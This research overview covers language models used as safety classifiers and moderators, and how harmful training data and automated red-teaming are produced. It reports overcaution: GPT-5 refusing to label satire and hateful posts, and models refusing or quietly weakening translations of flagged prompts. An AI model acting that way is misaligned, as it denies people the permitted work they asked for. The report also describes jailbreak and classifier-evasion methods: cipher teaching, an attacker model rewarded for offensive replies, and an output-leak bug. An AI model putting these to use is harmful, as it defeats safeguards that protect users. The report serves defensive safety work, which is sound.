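The 46.3% score comes from a strict measure, which counts an item as correct only if the model is right on every policy in the prompt. If a prompt contained ten policies and the model's mistakes were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score only about 46%.

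Each gpt-oss-safeguard model is a gpt-oss model trained further on policies. This training raised the score by 13.8 percentage points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one. OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data during the training, so the gain probably came from practice at applying policies and not from new hazardous knowledge. Size made much less difference, with the larger safeguard model beating the smaller one by only 2.7 points. Both slightly outscored gpt-5-thinking, which surprised OpenAI given how small they are.

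These results suggest that, on this test, knowing more about the world adds little once a model knows the basics. But the test is internal, and its items may not involve much slang or specialist science. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The model's written reasoning can also contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt.

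### What the policy doesn't tell the model

Some hateful statements contain no hateful words. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models used as moderators, includes the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B, which raises few false alarms, did not. The benchmark also gives an example of the opposite mistake, where a model flagged a harmless remark someone made about themselves. A moderator needs to understand what a statement would mean for the people it concerns, not just check it against a list of slurs.

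Some groups have reclaimed slurs once aimed at them, and a policy may allow members to use those words about themselves. To apply such a rule, the model has to know which words a group has reclaimed and work out from the post whether its writer belongs to that group.

Coded language tests a model's knowledge more directly. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) studies terms that users of extremist platforms choose or alter to get past moderation. For example, some of these users use the ordinary name "Abdul" as an insult. A policy against insulting Muslims doesn't include this information, and a filter that blocked the name would block thousands of people called Abdul. The model must already have learned the hateful use and be able to recognise it from the surrounding text.

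A good prompt can help a model use what it knows. *IYKYK* (2025) describes a study by Mendelsohn and colleagues (2023) on dogwhistles, expressions with a hidden meaning for a particular audience. They checked a language model's explanations against a glossary of 300 such expressions. The model did better when the prompt included cues such as a definition of a dogwhistle. A general definition doesn't contain the meaning of any particular expression, so the model must have learned those meanings elsewhere.

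In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate version of this idea on newer models. They collected 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, and people marked the coded expressions in them. They then gave three models a taxonomy of the ways people disguise meaning, and compared it with four existing taxonomies and with a prompt without a taxonomy. All three models did best with the researchers' taxonomy, both at identifying posts with coded language and at finding the coded words.

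The gains over the best rival taxonomy were modest. Accuracy at identifying posts rose by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 2.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.9 for Sonnet 4.6. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for coded and ordinary posts, rose by 4.3, 2.2 and 1.3 points respectively. Firoozfar and colleagues argue that mechanisms of disguise are more stable than the expressions themselves, so a taxonomy of mechanisms should help with new slang. This is plausible, because knowing that people replace words with similar-sounding ones could help a model interpret an unfamiliar phrase. But the experiment varied the prompt and not the model's knowledge, so it can't show how well a model would do with slang it had never seen.

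*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested whether models could detect coded language, such as the complaint in its title, in Chinese restaurant and product reviews. The prompt defined coded language and gave examples. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest recall but lower precision, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest F1. The reviews weren't hate speech, but a platform looking for coded hate would face the same trade-off between missed posts and false alarms.

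A platform can fill some gaps in a model's knowledge by adding new terms to the policy, which is much faster than retraining. This works less well for a whole vocabulary. A glossary of 300 terms with a one-line explanation for each would take several thousand tokens, far more than the 400 to 600 that OpenAI recommends for a policy. The platform also has to discover a term before it can add it.

### Prompted and trained classifiers

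On public benchmarks, a prompted model can match a classifier trained for the job. In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked eight open chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters whether messages were unsafe. The models' average F1 scores across five datasets ranged from 82.9% to 86.7%. Of nine dedicated safety classifiers, WildGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard did best, at 85.6%, while Llama Guard 3 reached 78.9% and ShieldGemma 66.9%.

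But that comparison provides little evidence about how well models apply written policies. The models had to mark a message as unsafe if it might violate any safety policy, and the prompt named some broad categories, such as hate and malware, so they relied mostly on their own definitions of harm. The dedicated classifiers also have built-in definitions, which may not match the labels in each dataset. ShieldGemma, for instance, covers only four kinds of harm.

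Sharma and colleagues compared the two approaches on a harder problem, defending Claude 3.5 Sonnet against attempts to extract information about chemical weapons. They built the trained classifiers on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompted classifiers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three versions: one with instructions only (zero-shot), one that reasoned before answering (chain-of-thought), and one with 32 labelled examples in the prompt (32-shot). The trained classifiers stopped the most jailbreaks, caused the smallest rise in refusals on real traffic, and cost the least to run.

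The trained classifiers cost less mainly because they used a smaller model. In a sample of Anthropic's traffic, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so most of a classifier's work was reading. Chain-of-thought classifiers also wrote about 480 tokens of reasoning per exchange. At Anthropic's prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where an output token cost five times as much as an input token, these figures imply that the zero-shot and 32-shot versions would have added about 89% to the cost of running the chatbot, and the chain-of-thought version would have roughly doubled it. The trained Haiku classifiers added 23.7%. A prompted Haiku would have cost about as much as a trained one, so training saves money by letting a small model do the job well enough.

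Sharma and colleagues also varied the number of examples in the prompt, choosing ones that the zero-shot classifier had misclassified. More examples generally helped, but the prompted classifier still performed worse than the smaller trained one. Each example makes the prompt longer, which limits how many a developer can add.

Besides their training, the trained classifiers had the advantage of a more detailed policy. Their constitution had long lists of harmful and harmless topics, while the zero-shot prompt had only a general description of chemical-weapons information, a rule against teaching the chatbot ciphers and some advice about disguised requests. A prompt with the full constitution, or a model trained to apply policies, might have done better. The experiment is good evidence for training a classifier when the harm is well defined and attackers are persistent, but weaker evidence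 about how well a prompted classifier can perform at its best.

### When the moderator refuses

Harmlessness training can interfere with moderation because a request to label a hateful post contains the post itself. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) tested GPT-5 on posts that combine images and text, and the model refused to judge 261 of them (22.16%). Ninety of the refusals involved two types of post with openly hateful elements but no hateful intent overall, such as satire or condemnation of hatred. GPT-5 also refused to label many posts that were hateful.

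The refusal rate fell to 6.54% when the researchers reorganised the task as a trial. In their system, a "prosecutor" lists the evidence in the post, a structured debate follows and a "judge" gives the verdict. They think this works because it asks the model to assess evidence instead of seeming to ask it for hate speech. The procedure also adds several steps of analysis, which may explain part of the drop. Either way, GPT-5 evidently knew enough to judge many of the posts it had refused.

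When a model refuses to label a post, researchers have to decide how to count the refusal. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), a study of hateful memes, counted every refusal on content-policy grounds as "hateful". A cautious platform might do the same. But under that rule, GPT-5's 90 refusals on satire and similar posts would count as false positives, and the model would get credit for catching hateful posts it had declined to assess.

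Refusals can also be uneven across groups. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive language. The models refused more often when the meaning was more toxic and when the target was a nationality, a religion or a political ideology. Translating English posts into Chinese, rewriting them and translating them back substantially reduced refusals. Rewriting may provoke more refusals than labelling because it requires a model to produce new text. But if labelling shows the same pattern, a model used as a moderator would work less well for some groups than for others.

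A developer might respond by using a helpful-only model, but there is little evidence on whether that would improve moderation. The cleanest test would be to give the same posts and policy to two versions of one model, with and without harmlessness training. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test on their three versions of Haiku, but they fine-tuned each version as a classifier first. The helpful-only version did worse than the base model.

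gpt-oss-safeguard suggests that a model can learn to moderate without losing most of its harmlessness training. OpenAI also tested the safeguard models as ordinary chatbots and asked graders whether their answers were safe. On its standard requests for forbidden content, they generally scored within one to three percentage points of the original gpt-oss models. On harder conversations the results were more mixed. The share of safe answers about violent wrongdoing fell from 74.4% to 65.7% for the smaller model, while its score on sexual content involving minors rose from 86.6% to 96.7%. OpenAI doesn't recommend using either safeguard model as a chatbot, and a moderator that only returns labels to a platform has fewer chances to do harm with an unsafe answer.

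### Recognising harm without refusing it

A model can also make the opposite mistake and help with a request that it would label as harmful. Yang and colleagues tested this with harmful prompts from OpenAI's 2022 dataset. They asked a model whether each prompt was unsafe, then had the same model answer the prompt with no added safety instructions, and separately assessed whether the answer was harmful. For about 5% of the harmful prompts, the model labelled the prompt unsafe but still gave a harmful answer.

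The exact figure depends on the judge, but the result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal are separate inside chat models. It also gives developers a practical reason to run moderation as a separate step. When answering a user, a model may comply with a request that it could flag as harmful, and so block, if classification were its only task.

Yang and colleagues' own detection method, Prefix Probing, skips the question and measures how inclined the model is to refuse. For each prompt, it compares the probabilities of several possible openings to the model's answer:

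score = average log-probability of refusal openings − average log-probability of agreement openings

For Qwen2.5-72B, the agreement openings include "Sure! Here's" and the refusal openings include "I strongly discourage". If the score exceeds a threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmful. The model has already processed the prompt to answer it, so checking ten short openings adds only about 0.014 seconds.

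Performance depends heavily on the openings. With handwritten ones, Qwen3-8B had an AUC of 0.299, which is worse than guessing. An automatic search using 30 harmful and 30 harmless examples found openings that raised it to 0.840. With Qwen2.5-72B, the method reached an average F1 of 86.1% across the five datasets, slightly better than the 84.9% from asking the same model directly. On the dataset designed to include jailbreaks, it scored 81.5%, below the largest Qwen3Guard's 89.7%.

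Prefix Probing depends on the same harmlessness training that can make a model refuse when prompted to moderate content. It would presumably work poorly on a helpful-only model, which is less likely to refuse anything. Its results also depend on what the model has already been trained to refuse. The method doesn't use a written policy, so a platform couldn't edit one to allow reclaimed slurs or ban a new dare.

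## How are harmful examples written to train classifiers?

A classifier learns from examples of what it should catch, and real examples are hard to get. People rarely ask chatbots about nuclear weapons, and their conversations are private. Some of the relevant science is classified, so a company may not be allowed to see it. Collecting and labelling examples by hand also takes time, which is a problem when a new kind of attack appears. Developers therefore have language models write many of the examples. For this job, a harm-fluent model is one that is able and willing to write harmful content.

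### Hate speech from GPT-3

In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used OpenAI's large pretrained model GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign. Minority groups are so often the targets of abuse that a classifier trained on posts scraped from the web can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of hate. In one earlier dataset, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic. The team balanced the toxic and benign statements about each group so that the name alone would not predict the label. They could also ask GPT-3 for hate without slurs or swearwords, which is hard to find by searching for keywords.

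The researchers collected toxic sentences about each group from hate forums and Reddit, and benign ones from blogs and news articles. They gave GPT-3 a handful of these sentences at a time, and it continued with a similar one. They then added its best outputs to the examples. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so the researchers had no refusals to overcome.

For 14,174 of the statements, they also set GPT-3 against an existing hate-speech classifier. As GPT-3 wrote, they scored each possible next word like this:

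score = 0.5 × log p(word, given the text so far) + 0.5 × log p(wrong label, given the text with that word)

The first probability comes from GPT-3 and keeps the sentence fluent, and the second comes from the classifier. When the prompt is toxic, the wrong label is "benign", so the method favours hateful sentences that the classifier misses. When the prompt is benign, it favours harmless sentences that the classifier flags.

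In a sample of 792 generated sentences, 90% could pass for human writing. Further training on the generated statements improved existing classifiers by 7% to 19% on three human-written datasets. Training on a model's hate speech can therefore help classifiers detect hate speech written by people. Unlike hate speech, though, instructions for making a weapon require accurate technical detail.

### From a constitution to a training set

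Sharma and colleagues needed examples of both questions and answers about chemical weapons. Their constitution prohibits help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and with getting around the controls on buying them. The much longer list of permitted content covers harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of cooking, harmless content on other subjects, and harmful content on other subjects, such as making a fake ID. Some of the harmless entries on other subjects, such as "accessing a college laboratory", resemble prohibited ones. Fake IDs are permitted only because the classifier covers just chemical weapons, and other safeguards have to deal with them.

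A helpful-only model writes queries across all these categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each query. Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or go off topic. Labelling a refusal as a harmful answer would train the classifier to block refusals, so the team prompts a second model to find accidental refusals and then removes them.

The team then varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation), and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also combines these changes. Each new version keeps its original label, because a request for help with a nerve agent is still harmful in French. The team also trains the input classifier to block attempts to teach the chatbot a code, because an output classifier might not detect harmful content in an answer written in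 that code.

Finally, the team adds pools of ordinary, harmless queries and answers. These came from outside contractors instead of Anthropic's users.

Automated red-teaming is an optional additional step in which a helpful-only model uses descriptions of known jailbreaks to generate new ones. The model outlines the whole conversation, then fills in each stage, which produces longer and more complex attacks than writing everything at once.

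Sharma and colleagues did not run this pipeline with an assistant that refuses harmful requests, so the table gives a judgement of how one would probably do at each step.

| Step | Would a refusing assistant do? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List permitted and prohibited categories | Yes | The list names dangerous subjects without explaining them |
| Write queries | Partly | It might refuse to write some harmful questions, or tone them down |
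| Write harmful answers | No | This is what harmlessness training teaches it not to do |
| Write harmless answers | Yes | These include refusals and safe explanations |
| Remove accidental refusals | Mostly | It only has to label the text, though it may sometimes decline to read it |
| Translate and paraphrase | Partly | It has to reproduce harmful requests and answers |
| Add benign pools | Yes | People can supply these without any model |
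| Invent new jailbreaks | Probably not | It has to help attack another model |

The harmful answers are the hardest part to replace and require the most technical knowledge, but Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether a classifier trained on invented instructions would do worse.

### Which examples help

Sharma and colleagues did test several other ingredients by leaving them out, retraining the classifiers and comparing the results. Adding examples generated from the list of permitted categories to the pool of ordinary harmless text improved the classifiers' robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%.

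Training on harmless examples helps a classifier catch harmful ones, probably because it affects where the developer can set the threshold for blocking. A classifier that has seen few examples of harmless chemistry gives fairly high scores to questions about fertiliser or cleaning products. To keep false positives within the limit, the developer has to raise the threshold, and more attacks then score below it. More examples of harmless chemistry bring those scores down, so the developer can lower the threshold without blocking more ordinary users.

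Leaving out any one of the three permitted parts hurt performance, especially for the output classifier. An assistant that refuses harmful requests could write two of the three. But the third covers other kinds of harm, including bombs, ransomware and phishing, so writing answers in those categories would again require a model that doesn't refuse.

More training data helped too, and so in general did more kinds of variation.

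Invented jailbreaks were less reliable. Many attacks counted as successful even though the target model's harmful output didn't answer the original question. The attacks were mostly noise, so adding them to the training data made the classifiers worse. The team then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each attack's result with a helpful-only model's direct answer to the same question, and kept only the attacks whose results overlapped enough. This shows that a harmful example has to be relevant, but not that it has to be correct, since the helpful-only answer could contain mistakes.

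To balance the attacks, the team added a similar number of harmless questions about the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. When the team used both sets, they generally made up less than 2% of the training samples combined. They improved the prototype that human red-teamers attacked. The team left both sets out when training the later chemical-weapons classifiers, because the harmless questions were too close to the prohibited categories and confused the training.

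The invented jailbreaks did not contribute to the paper's automated test results, which come from those later classifiers. According to Anthropic's summary, the team tried 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and the system used 23.7% more compute.

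The team discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, so the test contained only attacks with a good chance of working. The 86% therefore doesn't mean that most jailbreaks work on an unguarded Claude.

### Testing a nuclear classifier without sharing secrets

Generated examples can also let organisations work together when they cannot share their data. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, and the department's national laboratories to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they could not exchange real examples.

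NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept its security classification low enough for Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, the company used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds more, some worrying and some benign. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

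In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Because there were no false positives, the 3.8% overall error rate came entirely from the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed, which means about 73% of the test prompts were harmful.

The test therefore had relatively few benign prompts. If there were 300 prompts in all, for example, only about 80 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80. Real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare, so at a 3% false-positive rate, false alarms would far outnumber the worrying conversations.

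Real traffic was harder to classify. Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's conversations, and it wrongly flagged some that were only about current events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic red-teamers who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence that the classifier works than a test designed around it, but the red-teamers were deliberately writing worrying prompts and may not write like someone who wants a weapon.

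This project used the generated prompts mostly to check the classifier. Questions about a weapon reveal far less than answers do. A model can write a worrying question about enriching uranium even if it can't explain how to enrich it.

### How open projects get harmful text

Researchers outside the large laboratories usually have no helpful-only version of a leading model. Three projects that have released their training data or classifiers used different substitutes.

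*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney et al., 2025) reports that the full WildGuard dataset has about 92,000 samples and that GPT-4, a commercial assistant, generated 85% of the training portion. GPT-4's harmlessness training evidently didn't stop it from helping to write a large safety dataset. But the 85% includes harmless samples as well as harmful ones, so it doesn't show how readily GPT-4 wrote the harmful ones.

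Ghosh and colleagues also found that WildGuard's data has little on child sexual abuse or on suicide and self-harm. These gaps might come from a model refusing to write such examples, or the dataset's designers may have asked for fewer of them. Using GPT-4 also placed legal limits on commercial use of the data.

Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted data that companies could use freely. They took prompts from existing collections, including Anthropic's public harmlessness data and a set of jailbreaks. They generated the answers with Mistral-7B-v0.1, an open model they describe as unaligned. It complied with many of the harmful requests, so the team did not need a laboratory's internal model to get harmful answers.

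The first model complied so often that the data contained too few refusals. A classifier must be trained to recognize a refusal as a safe answer to an unsafe question, so the team prompted another open model, Gemma-2-27B, to refuse harmful requests in various ways. Refusals are the only kind of answer to harmful requests that a safety-trained model can supply in large numbers. Gemma wrote 5,200 of the 17,368 answers in the dataset, and adding them improved the resulting classifiers.

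Twelve human annotators did much of the labelling. They made 86,736 annotations, at least three per conversation, and agreed with one another about 74% of the time. They judged each conversation as a whole, so when they marked one as unsafe, a "jury" of three open models decided whether the answer was harmful or only the question. The finished dataset has 34,248 samples. A classifier the team trained on it roughly matched WildGuard and outperformed Llama Guard 3, which Meta had built from the same starting model.

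The team didn't check whether Mistral's answers were coherent, because it mainly wanted a balance of safe and unsafe ones. The classifier still performed well, which suggests that harmful training answers don't all have to be well written or accurate. But the dataset covers broad categories such as harassment, threats and illegal weapons, and the result may not carry over to chemical weapons, where a single detail can separate a textbook fact from useful help.

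*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute in India, describes an open version of Anthropic's approach. The team used a constitution with 2,940 subcategories to generate most of its roughly 1.26 million training and test prompts. About 35% of the prompts are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are everyday requests. The classifier checks only what users ask, so the team didn't have to produce harmful answers, which would have been the hardest part to get from a model that refuses harmful requests.

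The report doesn't name the model that wrote the English prompts, but it does name the models that translated them into 46 languages:

| Languages | Translating model |
|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean and eight Indic languages | Qwen 397B |
| Arabic, Persian and Urdu | gpt-oss-120b |
| European languages, Turkish and Hebrew, and six Southeast Asian languages | Grok 4.20 |
| Seven African languages | Qwen Max |

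These models sometimes refused to translate harmful prompts, so the team lost between 5% and 20% of them in most languages, and more in languages with little training text. The models still translated most of the prompts, so a developer who needs only harmful questions can get many of them from models that sometimes refuse.

Refusals can also corrupt the data. In one case, a model answered in Swahili that it couldn't help, and the refusal ended up in the dataset with a "harmless" label because the software checked only for English refusals. The team then scored each translation by how similar its meaning was to 16 standard refusal phrases. Refusals in other languages scored 0.85 to 0.95 and genuine translations 0.40 to 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separated them.

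A model that refuses harmful requests can also weaken one while appearing to translate it. A request for step-by-step instructions might come back as a general question about the subject. The team had another model check whether each harmful translation kept its original intent, but the check worked badly for some African languages. In a test on Amharic, the checker wrongly rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations, so the team turned it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

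The finished classifier is much worse in some languages than in others. The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in European ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this partly to refusals, which left the Indic and Southeast Asian languages with fewer harmful examples. But harmful prompts make up a larger share of the report's Indic data (28.7%) and Southeast Asian data (30.1%) than of its European data (26.7%). A shortage of harmful examples should also make a classifier miss harmful prompts rather than flag safe ones. The quality of the translations or of the starting model in those languages may matter more.

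### Does generated text resemble real misuse?

The main objection to all these projects is that models don't write the way dangerous users do. Generated prompts tend to be grammatical, explicit and similar to one another, while real ones may be short, misspelled or evasive. A classifier trained on generated prompts might learn to recognise the model's style instead of the harm.

An early version of HaloGuard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The team had translated only harmful prompts, so almost everything the classifier saw in other scripts was harmful. Translating harmless prompts as well reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The team also put both harmful and harmless prompts into role-play, code blocks and ciphers, so that a disguise alone wouldn't reveal the label.

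To train the classifier to detect intent, *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that share their subject and much of their vocabulary. For example, a request for help with arson and a question about how investigators determine the cause of a fire might both mention accelerants and ignition points, so a classifier that relies on the word "accelerant" will get one of them wrong.

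The HaloGuard team also gave the generating model existing prompts to imitate in length, tone and vocabulary. This makes the results less uniform, but people didn't write all of the existing prompts. The largest source was WildGuard, whose training data came mostly from GPT-4, so some of the style meant to make HaloGuard's examples realistic may come from another model.

The smaller HaloGuard model had an average F1 of 90.9% on seven public benchmarks, compared with 87.0% for the best other open classifier tested. The team kept the benchmarks' test portions out of training, but the training data drew on the training portions of four of them, so the result only partly measures performance on unfamiliar material.

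Developers can check fairly well whether a classifier blocks harmless questions, because they have plenty of real harmless conversations to test it on. When a classifier blocked too many harmless questions of one kind, Sharma and colleagues could add that kind to the permitted list, generate new examples and retrain. Preliminary experiments suggested that this reduced false positives.

Confirmed examples of real attacks are rare, so it is hard to check how many a classifier catches. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,681 held-out generated attacks that used techniques missing from the training data. This is a fair test of whether the classifiers can handle new techniques, but the team chose all the techniques and all ten underlying questions.

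In the public challenge of February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking a Claude model behind the classifiers. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that drew detailed answers to every question. Nobody could have predicted how long this would take from the 4.4% success rate on generated attacks, because that rate was measured on a fixed list and determined people learn from their failures.

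The challenge was easier than real misuse in some ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although a developer could normally respond to a new attack by generating examples of it and retraining. The later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* resisted attacks better. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack produced answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's.

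HaloGuard's developers train their classifier on this kind of attack. Each week, outsiders submit attacks for four days, and the team spends the next three retraining the classifier on the ones that worked. Participants earn more for attacks that are effective and new, which discourages them from repeating the same trick. The developers haven't yet published figures on how much each cycle improves the classifier.

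## What do helpful-only models do in red-teaming and evaluation?

When developers test a system, they use helpful-only models to write attacks, to supply reference answers that show what an unguarded model would say, to grade results, and to replace the released model in tests of dangerous abilities. The case for using a model that doesn't refuse is strong for reference answers and tests of dangerous abilities, but much weaker for grading. For writing attacks, it depends on how hard the target is to provoke.

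### A chatbot questioned by its own base model

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022), an early large test of this kind, used an ordinary base model as the attacker to search for questions that made a chatbot give offensive replies. The attacker and the chatbot were both Gopher, a DeepMind base model with 280 billion parameters, but with different prompts. The chatbot's prompt was a written introduction placed before each conversation. The judge was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots.

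The attacker's first prompt was the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1. Gopher continued the list, and the team collected 500,000 different questions this way. About 3.7% of them (18,444) led to a reply that the judge classified as offensive.

The researchers then tried three ways to get harder questions. One was to put five of the earlier questions into the prompt as examples, favouring those that had worked:

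chance of selection ∝ e^(10 × r)

Here r is the judge's estimated probability that the chatbot's reply was offensive. A question whose reply was rated 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply was rated 0.1. Another method was to fine-tune Gopher on the questions that had drawn offensive replies.

The last method was reinforcement learning, with a reward of −log(1 − r) for each question, where r was the estimated probability that the reply was offensive. A reply rated 50% likely to be offensive earned about 0.7, and one rated 99% likely earned about 4.6. A penalty discouraged the attacker from drifting far from its earlier writing. With the weakest penalty, over 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, but the attacker kept using one weakness it had found, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if nobody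 could see it. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as those written by paid people.

The model and the people also found different problems. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human-written dataset. Some failures also suggested a fix. The chatbot repeatedly told a joke about dyslexic people, which the team traced to 546 copies in Gopher's training corpus.

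Perez and colleagues changed the prompt to look for other harms. They generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 of the replies contained one. Some were real numbers that the chatbot gave as its own, including a hospital's. Of the replies to the original 500,000 questions, 1,709 copied at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. They also had the attacker hold whole conversations with the chatbot. The chatbot's replies tended to become more offensive as the conversations went on, and one offensive reply made another more likely.

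Most of this work required little willingness to write harmful text. Only 2.3% of the questions from the first method were offensive themselves, compared with 36% of the questions people wrote. A simple pattern-matching program served as the judge for phone numbers and copied text. Gopher was a base model, so it had not been trained to refuse when the team did ask it to provoke the chatbot.

Perez and colleagues found that smaller models also worked as attackers. *No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) describes a similar pipeline that uses smaller, publicly available models to produce questions that draw offensive replies from widely used models.

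### Harder targets

Perez's chatbot had a written introduction but no harmlessness training, so ordinary questions could draw bad replies from it. Current assistants have had that training, and many are also guarded by separate classifiers. Developers also worry more about detailed help with weapons than about rude replies. A list of casual questions is unlikely to reveal much about these assistants.

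Sharma and colleagues therefore use the automated red-teaming described earlier, in which a helpful-only model plans the attacks. The team saves successful attacks and uses some as examples in later prompts, much as Perez's team reused its best questions. Helpful-only models also do the first round of judging, checking whether the target refused and whether its answer was harmful under a specific definition.

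An assistant with harmlessness training might refuse to plan such attacks, but there is little evidence that attackers need a helpful-only model. Some people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers in 2024 and 2025 used other language models to help develop their attacks, and the public doesn't normally have access to a lab's helpful-only model.

Automated tools also helped against one of Anthropic's later designs, the two-stage cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts using such tools found, with substantial effort, an attack that drew fully detailed answers to every question. They were working outside the company's bounty programme, whose participants found no such attack.

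### Scoring an answer against an unguarded one

A small classifier can recognise an insult, but it is harder to tell whether an answer about a weapon would help someone. Sharma and colleagues assess this with the checklist method mentioned earlier, in which a grader looks for points taken from helpful-only answers.

As a harmless example, suppose the forbidden question is how to bake a sourdough loaf. The helpful-only model answers it five times. For each answer, a language model lists the important details and groups them by topic, such as the proportion of water or the oven temperature. The language model then merges the five lists into a scoring checklist, or rubric, and generally drops topics that appear in only one or two answers. The rubric gives no credit for words from the question, so an answer can't score by repeating "sourdough".

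If the rubric has 12 topics, the five answers might cover 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 of them, for an average of 8. This is realistic, because most of the helpful-only answers in Sharma's study covered about two thirds of the merged rubric. The average, a, sets the score that an attack must reach. In Anthropic's bug bounty, described below, the pass mark was half the average, rounded up:

pass mark = ⌈a ÷ 2⌉

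An attack on the bread question would succeed only if it got the guarded chatbot to give information on at least four topics, such as the proportion of water, the rising time, the oven temperature and the baking time. Several details on the same topic count as one.

For the later automated tests, the team lowered the pass mark to a quarter of the average, with a minimum of two topics:

pass mark = max(2, ⌈a ÷ 4⌉)

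The bread answer would then need only two topics. To compensate, the team added a final check in which a language model decides whether the answer addresses the original question. The team reviewed results by hand and found that separating this decision from the counting reduced the number of harmless answers marked as harmful.

Attackers often ask for answers in code, which could hide the details from both the grader and the classifiers. So before an answer is scored, a language model reads the attacker's prompt, works out how the answer might be disguised, writes decoding instructions and uses them to rewrite the answer in plain English.

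Both pass marks depend on the helpful-only model. An assistant that refused would leave the rubric nearly empty, so the model must answer harmful requests as well as know the subject.

The rubric measures how much an answer has in common with the helpful-only answers, not whether it is correct. If all five bread recipes gave the same wrong oven temperature, the rubric would include the mistake, and a candidate answer would earn a point for repeating it. This matters because Sharma and colleagues are mainly concerned about people without expertise, who can't check instructions and so need them to be accurate.

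### The bug bounty

Anthropic used this scoring in a two-month bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. The company invited 405 of about 800 applicants, including academics and professional red-teamers, to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by an early set of classifiers. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

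Participants had to find a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got answered, and paid $95,000 in total. For most of the programme, participants could submit an attack, learn which answers had passed and try once more.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of the helpful-only model's answers, and nine answered more than six to that standard. When Anthropic required as much detail as the helpful-only answers, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. The questions varied in difficulty, with four reports passing the hardest and more than 30 passing the easiest.

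Anthropic's central estimate of the time spent attacking the system was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The system is usually said to have withstood over 3,000 hours of attacks, which is close to the bottom of that range. Anthropic estimated the time from usage logs and adjusted it using participants' own reports, which may have been too high.

One report did seem to answer everything, but a software error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues attribute the apparent success to this error, not to a failure of the classifiers. An attacker could exploit either kind of flaw, so a fair test has to cover the whole product.

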